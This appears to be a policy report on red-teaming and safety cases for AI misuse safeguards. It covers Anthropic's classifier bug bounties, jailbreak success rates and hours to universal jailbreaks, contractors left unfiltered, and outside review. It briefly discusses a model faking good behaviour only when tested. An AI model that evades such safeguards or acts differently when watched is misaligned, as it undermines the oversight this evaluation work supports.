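*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that red-team results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get. It adds that people often base decisions on these studies without knowing when the assumptions stop applying. Developers can help by reporting these details with the results, but some problems require changing the test.

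Time is the most obvious shortage before a product launch. One person working 40 hours a week needs nearly five weeks to reach the 184-hour target, and 23 weeks to reach the 921 hours that more persistent attackers would require. Adding people doesn't solve this, because 23 people working eight hours each would also total 184 hours, but none would have tried an attack that takes longer than a day to develop. The remedy is to start testing early, with safeguards that are close to final, and to report each person's hours as well as the total. If time runs out, the developer should say that it has confirmed only the resistance it measured.

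A good test result can become out of date when a developer changes the model or its classifiers, or adds a feature such as web search or the ability to process longer documents. The AI Security Institute suggests testing again after any significant change. A developer that updates its safeguards every day can't repeat a five-week exercise each time, but it can rerun its automated tests and all known successful attacks after every update, and bring back the red team for larger changes. It also needs to record the exact settings for each test.

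Developers sometimes test one system and unknowingly release another. Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks even when the classifier is sound. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) explains that developers test safeguards separately to find weak parts, and together because combined tests can reveal problems between parts that work well on their own. The final test should therefore use the complete product. If the developer offers the model in several ways, it should test each major version, and GovAI recommends reporting the results separately. Anthropic also ran its newest classifiers on real traffic for a month in a trial known as a shadow deployment, which let it measure how often they flagged customers' requests.

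A set of 50 requests is especially likely to be unrepresentative when there are too many routes to harm for it to cover, as in cybersecurity. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are particularly easy or particularly close to legitimate work. These are the hardest for safeguards to block, so if attackers can't get help with them, they probably can't get help with the others. The developer still has to support that inference with experiments or expert judgment.

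Finally, a model may refuse more often in tests than it does with customers, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues consider this unlikely for their hypothetical assistant. They see nobody with a motive to tamper with its training data so that it helps novices develop pathogens, and they doubt that a model would acquire goals of its own that such help would serve. They also judged in May 2025 that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to recheck that judgment for each new model. Part of their argument assumes that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm by itself, which is much harder to assume for a model like Astra.

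The best way to keep a model from behaving differently during a safeguard test is to make the test resemble ordinary use as closely as possible. Red-teamers can use normal customer accounts, without any label that identifies the exercise. The developer can also give the model similar requests inside and outside the test and compare its refusal rates. If the rates differ and the developer can't explain why, the test shouldn't count as evidence that the safeguards meet the target.

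## Published test results and what they prove

Much of the detailed public evidence about safeguards comes from tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may do. For example, Anthropic says Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemicals on the strictest international control list.

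In the first large test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added the classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and recruited red-teamers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. The red-teamers had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours and checked this against participants' own reports. The 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so the size of the test is uncertain by a factor of more than two. Anthropic later wrote that the classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks.

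Anthropic also reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. This is a large improvement, but it would not stop someone who could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. The classifiers also raised computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of customers' requests, which made the system hard to use in a real product.

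### Four versions of the classifiers

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four versions of a safeguard. The oldest checks requests and answers separately. An exchange classifier reads each answer together with its request. A two-stage cascade also reads both, but a classifier that uses little compute screens every conversation first and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. In the newest version, which they call production-grade, a probe does the screening. The probe is a simple calculation on values that the protected model already computes while writing an answer.

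The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, the attacks that worked on more than five of the eight target questions.

| Version | Protected model | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1–32 |
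| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 3–21 |
| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1–28 |

The intervals follow from the counts if every query is an independent attempt. They overlap too much to show which version is strongest. If the production-grade system were exactly as weak as the oldest one, the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems would on average be split in proportion to the number of queries, and there would be about a 15% chance that the production-grade system had one or none. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no stronger than the oldest design, there would be only about a 4.5% chance of a result this good.

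Even that comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic changed the protected model, the rewards and some of the questions between campaigns. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model matters much, since earlier tests suggested that resistance depends mainly on the classifiers.

The time needed to find attacks shows a slightly different pattern. Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest version got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and the people who found them reported working 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did as well, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty got all eight answers from the two-stage cascade, but the five high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of only 33 hours to find. In about 1,736 hours of work on the production-grade system, people found one high-risk vulnerability,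 which took 30 hours, and again nobody got all eight answers.

According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty had missed these in 569,000 queries. A bounty about a third that size found no universal jailbreak for the next version, the production-grade system, but equally skilled experts might still find one.

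Anthropic estimated the 1,736 hours from records of when people sent queries, in blocks of five minutes, so the figure would miss an evening spent reading and planning away from the model. Participants averaged about 114 queries an hour, or nearly two a minute, so they probably sent many of them with scripts. This makes the number of queries a poor guide to how many different ideas people tried.

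Cunningham and colleagues also tested a probe by itself on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. With its best settings, it let through about 1.4% of the attacks. Nobody had designed those attacks to evade the probe, so this figure is weaker evidence of its resistance than the bounty.

### What the classifiers cost

The largest improvement from 2025 to 2026 was in computing cost.

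| Version | Computing cost compared with separate checks | Customers' queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier uses more compute because it checks answers with a larger model. Most of the two-stage cascade's compute savings come from an updated version of the second-stage classifier, which by itself cuts compute to about a third. The cascade saves more by sending only about 10% of traffic to that classifier. The first-stage classifier accounts for about 77% of the remaining compute because it processes all traffic.

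The production-grade system removes almost all of that cost. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more computation, and the system then combines the two scores. If the oldest version still added about 23% to the cost of running the model, the production-grade system would add less than 1%, which would make expense a weak reason for a developer not to use it.

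The improvement in refusals is harder to judge because it depends on the baseline. The production-grade system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own rebuilt version of the old design. They also compare it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which suggests that refusals fell by almost nine-tenths. The production-grade system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade.

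Its refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, so it describes ordinary customers better than a set of test questions would. The rate counts justified refusals as well as wrongful ones, and it is a share of all queries, although the classifiers cover only a few subjects. If legitimate biology questions made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the refusals, the system would refuse 5% of them, ten times the limit of 1 in 200 in the example target. The true share is probably lower, but there is some reason for concern because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

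### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures robustness more simply, by how long the institute's own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By the time of the report, they had found one in every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, they could reliably get forbidden information nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

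The institute compares tests of two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, in which experts tried to get help with biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes with the first model, because it still had a publicly known weakness. With the second, they had to develop a new method, which took more than seven hours. This forty-fold increase is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, although each figure comes from a single exercise and different experts might have been much faster or slower.

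Seven hours is far below the 184-hour target in the invented example, but that target is for novices, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. A novice would have to need about 26 times as long for the second model to meet the target. The institute doesn't give a ratio, so its result doesn't show whether the safeguards would be strong enough. The measure also counts how often the model complied with harmful requests, which doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers.

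Safeguards against biological misuse don't automatically protect against other kinds of misuse. The institute found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker says that jailbreaking the latest models took about 30 minutes for some providers and about five hours for others, and that companies had made their models more robust only for a subset of misuse requests. A developer that reports how many hours its safeguards resisted attack should therefore give a separate figure for each kind of harm, because an average could hide a subject with almost no protection.

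More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. The institute compared scores on a science test with results from a public attack competition and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. This supports setting a robustness target, because developers can't expect resistance to improve automatically as their models become more capable.

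These figures cover models released up to October 2025, before Anthropic tried its production-grade system on real traffic. They do not measure the resistance of models released in 2026.

### Claude Fable 5 and the August 2026 Risk Report

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said that internal and external tests had found no universal jailbreak. CyberScoop pointed out that the company did not say whether testers had found partial ones. Nobody can estimate how hard the safeguards are to evade from such a statement without knowing how many testers there were, how long they worked and what partial successes they had.

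Partial jailbreaks could matter because some attackers need help with only one or two problems. Anthropic thinks that sustained help adds more risk than a single exchange. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is likely, but he argues that one conversation could still substantially help someone whose project has stalled on one step. A test that requires answers to all eight questions would count that conversation as a failure for the attacker.

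Anthropic reused Fable 5's biological safeguards for its successor, Fable 5.1. It can also reuse some of the test results, but the same level of resistance may not be enough for a more capable model. In the simple formula, if the new model raised an attacker's chance of success by three percentage points instead of two, the same safeguards would allow 50% more incidents. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any models it had released, so the old tests of its cybersecurity safeguards would be a weak basis for releasing them.

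According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows that the AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, which include bug bounties. He doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what attackers could find. A bug bounty that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than one would assume from the hours of testing alone.

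The same report describes a failure that no test of the classifiers would have caught. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that from May 2025 to April 2026, the biological and chemical classifiers did not run on conversations with the contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the usual logging. Outside vendors screened the contractors, many of them inadequately. Anthropic thinks a person planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

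Such a person would not have needed a jailbreak. If 2% of attackers would have found this route (an invented figure), the overall chance of getting past the safeguards would be at least 2%, even with perfect classifiers. That is twice the limit in the first example.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody exploited the gap, though it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about. A figure for hours of resistance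 therefore applies only to routes where the safeguards are running.

### What a test without a success shows

If *n* independent attackers each have a chance *p* of succeeding, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence, a developer sets that probability to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n*

The 3 in what statisticians call the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. At an average of 40 hours each, the 299 failed attempts needed to show a success rate below 1% take about 12,000 hours.

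The next table divides the published hours into 40-hour attempts. For the 2025 bounty, it assumes the best case, in which nobody succeeded.

| Exercise | Hours | Equivalent attempts | Successes | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to show a rate below 1% | 11,960 | 299 | 0 | 1% |
| 2025 bounty, best case | 4,720 | 118 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Production-grade system, all eight questions | 1,736 | 43 | 0 | 7% |
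| Production-grade system, more than five questions | 1,736 | 43 | 1 | 11% |

The share of attackers who would succeed may be far lower than 7% or 11%, but none of these exercises is large enough to show a rate below 1%.

The calculation also favors the exercises because it counts every 40 hours of effort as a separate attacker. One enthusiast who contributed 400 hours would count as ten independent attackers, even though someone who misses a weakness in the first 40 hours may well keep missing it.

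A developer can avoid dividing up the hours by assuming that every hour of work has the same small chance of producing a jailbreak. The average time to find one can then be estimated from the total hours, regardless of who worked them. But this assumption also changes the target. The 184-hour target in the first example assumed that evasion takes everyone equally long. If luck decides, some attackers will get through in their first few hours, so the average time has to be much longer. For attackers who persist for 40 hours on average, the chance of success is:

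*q = 40 / (40 + average hours needed)*

To keep *q* at 1%, the average time to a success has to be 3,960 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes three times as many hours without a success, or about 11,900. Counting attackers gives almost the same result. Nobody got all eight answers in 1,736 hours, so by the same method the average is at least 579 hours and *q* is at most about 6.5%.

Such a result still shows that people like the participants cannot easily evade the safeguards. If red-teamers needed an average of 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, the chance that they would find none in 1,736 hours would be less than one in ten million.

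The production-grade result could even be enough for a more limited release. Where vetting cut the number of attackers from 50 to 5, the developer could accept a *q* of up to 10%. The result would meet this limit if an attacker had to get all eight answers to succeed, and narrowly miss it if more than five were enough. The definition of success would therefore decide whether the developer could release the model, which is a good reason to set it before the test.

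### Why the true resistance may be lower or higher

A public product has many more users than any test has participants. In the production-grade campaign, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours. If 10,000 customers as skilled as the testers each spent an hour a year trying, they would find about six a year, and anyone who found one might publish it.

Attack methods will also change. A test can only include attacks that someone has already thought of, and determined attackers have often found ways around defences that had worked before. Automated tools can speed up the search, and the experts who found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade used them.

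A real attacker might also do worse than the tests suggest. One reason is that the AI Security Institute's testers specialise in evading safeguards, while a novice who wants to cause harm may have no such experience.

Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The model got 74.2% right without a jailbreak, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Guessing would give 25%, so the first jailbreak removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. Developers can't rely on this loss, because Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that do less damage, and the institute's jailbreaks produced answers close in quality to those of an unprotected model.

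Detection and bans could add more protection. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade system took 30 hours, which would be about 3,400 queries at the campaign's average pace. Cunningham and colleagues counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, so the classifiers would probably have blocked at least 170 of these. If the developer banned an account after 20 blocked queries, the attacker would have had eight accounts banned. If each ban added six hours, the invented figure used here, the total would rise from 30 hours to about 78, still well short of 184.

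Safeguards that eventually fail can still be worth having. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability before it becomes cheap and widely available. Defenders can use this time to strengthen other protections, so the value of another 100 hours of resistance depends partly on what they do with the delay.

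### Whether the results met a target

In the AI Security Institute's five-step plan, developers state their requirements first and judge the evidence last. Most published results don't include a minimum level of resistance that the safeguards had to reach, so outsiders can't check whether the developer kept to that order.

Cunningham and colleagues defined a successful attack and set several of the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with chatbots. But for resistance, they specified neither a maximum number of vulnerabilities nor a minimum number of hours. If red-teamers had found three vulnerabilities instead of one, the system would not have failed any stated condition. They call the newest version "production-grade" because it did better than the earlier ones with acceptable tradeoffs.

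This is reasonable for research into better classifiers, but it means the result can't show that a release condition was met. Anthropic could have announced beforehand that it would use the system only if 1,700 hours of red-teaming found no more than one high-risk vulnerability. The system would have passed, and critics could have argued about whether 1,700 hours was enough.

Anthropic came closer to the recommended order in May 2025, when it first released a model under its ASL-3 standard, a set of stricter protections for more dangerous models. In its report, Anthropic describes the main threat as jailbreaks that extract "detailed, accurate, and comprehensive information" for most questions in a domain. It sets out the safeguards it used to meet the standard, reports that testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and explains how it dealt with them. The standard came before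 the evidence, but in describing the threat Anthropic doesn't specify how long the safeguards must prevent such jailbreaks, or against whom, so it still had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

The public knew even less about the requirements for Fable 5. A week after calling for highly robust safeguards, Anthropic released the model without having published a number that would define them. After the launch, it published a detailed list of the cybersecurity harms that the model's classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. Outside testers can use this list to check whether the classifiers cover what they should. The list would have been more useful as a target if Anthropic had published it before the release.

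A company can also change the condition. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Although the threshold concerns capability rather than resistance to misuse, it affects which safeguards the company has to show are strong enough.

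Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release, but he would still prefer them to honour their thresholds even when that seems unnecessary, because a company under pressure to release a model will find reasons why the rule shouldn't apply.

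## The safety case and who decides that the target is met

A developer whose safeguards held for 200 hours when the target was 184 has passed its test, but it hasn't shown that a release is safe. The testers may have asked for the wrong kind of help, or the product may run with weaker settings than the system they attacked. In the safety case, the developer lists everything that must be true for the test result to justify a release, and gives evidence for each item.

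### The claims and what would defeat them

Clymer and colleagues arrange the argument as a tree. The claim at the top is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above a threshold, *T*. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could push the risk above *T* only by helping novices along one particular route, such as developing a known biological threat.
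- The safeguards, and the developer's response to new jailbreaks, keep the risk from that route below *T*.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as people can use the assistant.

The claim about the chosen route needs the most support, so it is split into several smaller claims. The next table lists the eleven claims at the ends of the branches, with the main evidence that Clymer and colleagues would use for each. The last column adds an example of a finding that would defeat each claim.

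| Claim | Evidence | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No other route to the harm matters | Experts' assessment of capability tests | The unprotected model gives substantial help with a route the red team never tried |
| The test requests represent what attackers need | Experts' assessment | Real attackers mostly ask for help that the test left out |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the released ones | A comparison of the two systems | The product uses a weaker classifier |
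| Red-teamers are more capable than novices, with enough resources and motivation | Their records, pay and independence | Ordinary users keep finding jailbreaks that the red team missed |
| The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | Reasons to think tampering and deception are implausible | The model refuses far more often in tests |
| The time added for bans is not too high | A separate test of identity checks, adjusted by experts | Attackers can buy verified accounts within minutes |
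| The uplift model does not understate the risk | Experts' assessment of its inputs and assumptions | Investigators find three times as many attempts a year as the developer assumed |
| If the safeguards suddenly failed, the risk would rise slowly | Simulations, with experts' assessment of their assumptions | Novices in a trial finish in days instead of months |
| The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | Its written procedures | A known universal jailbreak still works after six weeks, and access is unchanged |
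| The forecast for the next month is below *T* | The uplift model, using the latest test results | A new jailbreak raises the forecast above *T* |
| The safeguards stay in place | Written procedures, and a judgment that no outsider is likely to want and be able to remove them | The classifiers turn out to be off for one group of users |

The argument needs all eleven claims. If each had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be 57% (0.95¹¹). The chance that the risk exceeds *T* may be lower than the remaining 43%, because the developer chooses cautious assumptions throughout, and the margin left in one place may cover an error in another. But a reviewer who finds each claim convincing on its own can still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

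Six of the eleven claims depend wholly or partly on experts' judgment. The forecast is the only part of the argument that directly uses the number of hours the safeguards withstood. A larger red-teaming exercise therefore can't correct a safety case whose experts misjudged what attackers would ask for.

The claim that the developer will act within a month is also weaker than it looks. In May 2025, Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks in one to ten days, but thought that sophisticated attacks might take weeks or months. If a repair takes three months, the developer can meet its one-month limit only by restricting access. The claim then depends on whether managers would take a popular product away from customers, and written procedures are weak evidence that they would.

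The example in the last row is real. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations. The evidence Clymer and colleagues propose for this claim would not have revealed the gap, because an internal setting caused it rather than an outsider. A developer could get better evidence by sending known harmful requests through every route to the model each day and checking that the safeguards block them.

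### When inability is no longer a sufficient argument

In a safety case of this type, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous without safeguards. In an inability argument, the developer claims instead that even the unprotected model can't give enough help to cause severe harm. The evidence comes from capability tests, so the argument can fail if a better test shows that the model performs much better, for example with more computing time or suitable software tools.

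Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google treats the two arguments as separate ways to gain approval. If a model reaches no capability threshold, Google considers its risk acceptable for further development and release. A model that reaches a misuse threshold needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk.

Once a developer can no longer rule out that its model has reached the threshold, its safety case has to rest on safeguards rather than on the model's lack of capability. Waiting for proof that the model has reached the threshold would be wrong, because the developer bears the burden of proof. Anthropic followed this rule in May 2025, when it applied its safeguards analysis both to models that had crossed its threshold for weapons assistance and to models for which it had not ruled this out.

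Preparations have to begin even earlier because red-teaming can take weeks. For this reason, Google sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which will usually focus on safeguards. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to change the alert threshold.

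An inability argument may also no longer hold after the developer updates the model. The developer would then have to build a safeguards case for a product that people already use. Google repeats the full capability assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

Most safety cases for safeguards still contain an inability argument. To rule out other routes to the harm, the developer has to show that the model can't help enough along any of them to matter. A red team that tests only for help with a known virus provides no evidence about the model's ability to help design a new one.

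### How one safety case can set the target and show that it is met

Under version 1.0 of Google's framework, the developer needs a safety case to set the target but can't finish the case until after the tests. The developer can avoid this apparent circularity by writing the case in two stages. Before testing, it can argue that only one route matters, estimate how many people would try and how long they would persist, and decide how much added risk to tolerate. With the invented figures used earlier, these steps lead to the conclusion that if evasion takes at least 184 hours, the added risk will stay within the limit. That condition is the target. After testing, the developer adds evidence that evasion does take that long, that the red team was good enough and that the product matches the tested system. The completed case can then support a release.

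This works only if the developer does not change the first stage after seeing the results. Suppose the safeguards hold for 150 hours and miss a target that was calculated by assuming attackers would persist for 40 hours on average. If somebody now changes the 40 to 32, the target falls to 32 × ln 100, or about 147 hours, and the same safeguards pass. Experts could easily defend either figure, so a reviewer who sees only the finished document cannot tell that the assumption was changed.

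Sometimes the developer will have a good reason to change an assumption, such as a new study of how attackers behave. It can guard against suspicion by giving an outside reviewer a dated copy of the preliminary case before the tests and reporting the result under both the old and the new assumptions. Google does not promise either step in version 3.1, under which it develops the safeguards and the risk assessment together.

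### Who accepts the argument

Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". It describes a structure that allocates responsibility across all levels of the organisation, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating difficult questions, but doesn't name the people or committee who decide. In version 2.0, Google had given examples of its governance bodies, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council.

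Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out the policy. They shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in Anthropic.

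Naming the decision-makers makes them easier to hold responsible. But at OpenAI and Anthropic, the person who accepts the safety case also runs the business that wants to sell the model. An advisory group can make it embarrassing to overrule the safety staff, and OpenAI's board can go further. However, a board learns about the evidence mainly from the company's employees.

### The developer as judge of its own case

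Critics raised this objection before any of the current systems existed. In December 2024, Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing company Apollo Research, as saying that without hard constraints, "it is easy to do motivated reasoning". He worried that even companies that take safety seriously would cut their tests short to keep up with competitors.

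Even an honest developer has to interpret its own rules. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required it to make its model robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" it. The company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as a duty to identify the most likely ways that AI could help individuals obtain and use weapons of mass destruction, and to put significant obstacles in their way. It acknowledges stricter interpretations, such as guarding against every route, but rejects them because the burden would be disproportionate. Having written and interpreted the rule, Anthropic also collected the evidence and decided that it had complied.

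*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the release of new models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. The pause is evidence that internal review doesn't always end in approval. But outsiders can't tell from it how good the classifiers have to become, so they can't judge whether a later approval is equally honest.

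### What the published case left out

One reply to the critics is to publish the argument. Anthropic's 2025 report is the closest thing to a published safety case for the misuse safeguards of a real product. It connects a description of the threat to particular safeguards, test results and plans for repair, so readers can see how the company reached its conclusion. But it has several gaps when compared with the claim tree.

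The largest problem is the missing risk threshold, *T*. Anthropic says it is difficult to set a precise target because nobody can base estimates of the risk from AI-assisted weapons on solid real-world statistics. Without a threshold, it can't forecast whether the risk will stay below it, and readers can interpret the same results very differently. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers for the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so for all eight, taking 50 hours on average. A supporter can point to the 335 who never finished, while a critic can reply that a skilled person needs little more than a working week to get past the safeguards.

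Participants in that challenge also attacked earlier classifiers rather than the ones in the product. Anthropic warned that the product's classifiers might be less robust because they were smaller and designed to block fewer legitimate requests. The claim tree requires the tested safeguards to be no stronger than the released ones, and this evidence doesn't meet that requirement. Anthropic partly made up for this by having its own staff and outside partners test near-final versions.

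Anthropic's main analysis leaves out attackers who use the model only briefly. Anthropic recognises that someone might get a complete plan in a short time and carry it out over months without further help, but considers this less likely than a project with dozens of questions over several weeks. The safeguards offer less protection against such attackers, and against approaches to weapons that Anthropic did not focus on, though it doesn't claim that these other routes are harmless.

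The public version also omits commercially sensitive details, preliminary analyses and information that could help attackers. Some of this secrecy is necessary, but outsiders can't check the whole argument from the public version alone. Anthropic returned to the subject in a later Risk Report, whose chapter on known chemical and biological weapons includes evidence about universal jailbreaks and fixes for them.

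Google makes no general promise to publish its safety cases. In version 3.1, it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. If Google decides that its safeguards work, it can conclude that the risk is mitigated and that it has nothing to report.

### Review by government institutes

Government testers can see material that a company won't publish. In November 2024, the US and UK institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With jailbreaks, the model gave "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Anthropic had not yet applied its ASL-3 standard to any model, so the model had no target to meet. The institutes ran the tests under voluntary agreements, which don't give them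 a regulator's power to block a release.

The quality of an outside review also depends on what the developer provides. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. For a safeguards case, testers would need at least the unprotected model, so that they can grade jailbroken answers against its answers.

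### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The lack of customer data could matter for assessing misuse, because a reviewer would look for successful jailbreaks and wrongful refusals in customers' conversations.

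CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a cut without revealing what was removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the METR team works separately even from other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

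Other evaluators began with weaker rights. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. In October, SecureBio was in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. It was then reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, having already published a pilot review of the previous report. The organisation closest to the subject of the company's misuse safeguards therefore had the least freedom to publish its findings. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. By 30 November, Johnson described METR, SecureBio and Accenture, a consulting firm, as having "employee-like access", but did not say what publication rights they had.

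METR's published reviews of Anthropic's reports cover other risks. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed the February report's chapter on models that automate AI research. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument, and expected revisions did not change this view. One reason, given in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), is that Anthropic relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which had a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough. METR's conclusion did not establish that the risk was high, but it does show that an invited reviewer was willing to reject a developer's case in public.

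The reviews of the August report dealt with misalignment and automated research, and neither assessed the safeguards against misuse. METR published them on 20 October and 5 November, more than two months after Anthropic published the report on 14 August. A review that late can improve the next safety case, but it comes too late to affect a release that depends on the current one.

Some outside experts doubt that six people are enough. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell pointed out that banks get larger, rotating teams with decades of experience behind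 them. Anthropic also chose METR itself, whereas regulators choose bank examiners.

Funding could also affect evaluators' independence. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, a condition Accenture would find hard to meet when judging safeguards it is paid to help develop. Critics have compared such arrangements to the conflicts of interest in accounting, and want governments to do the evaluations instead.

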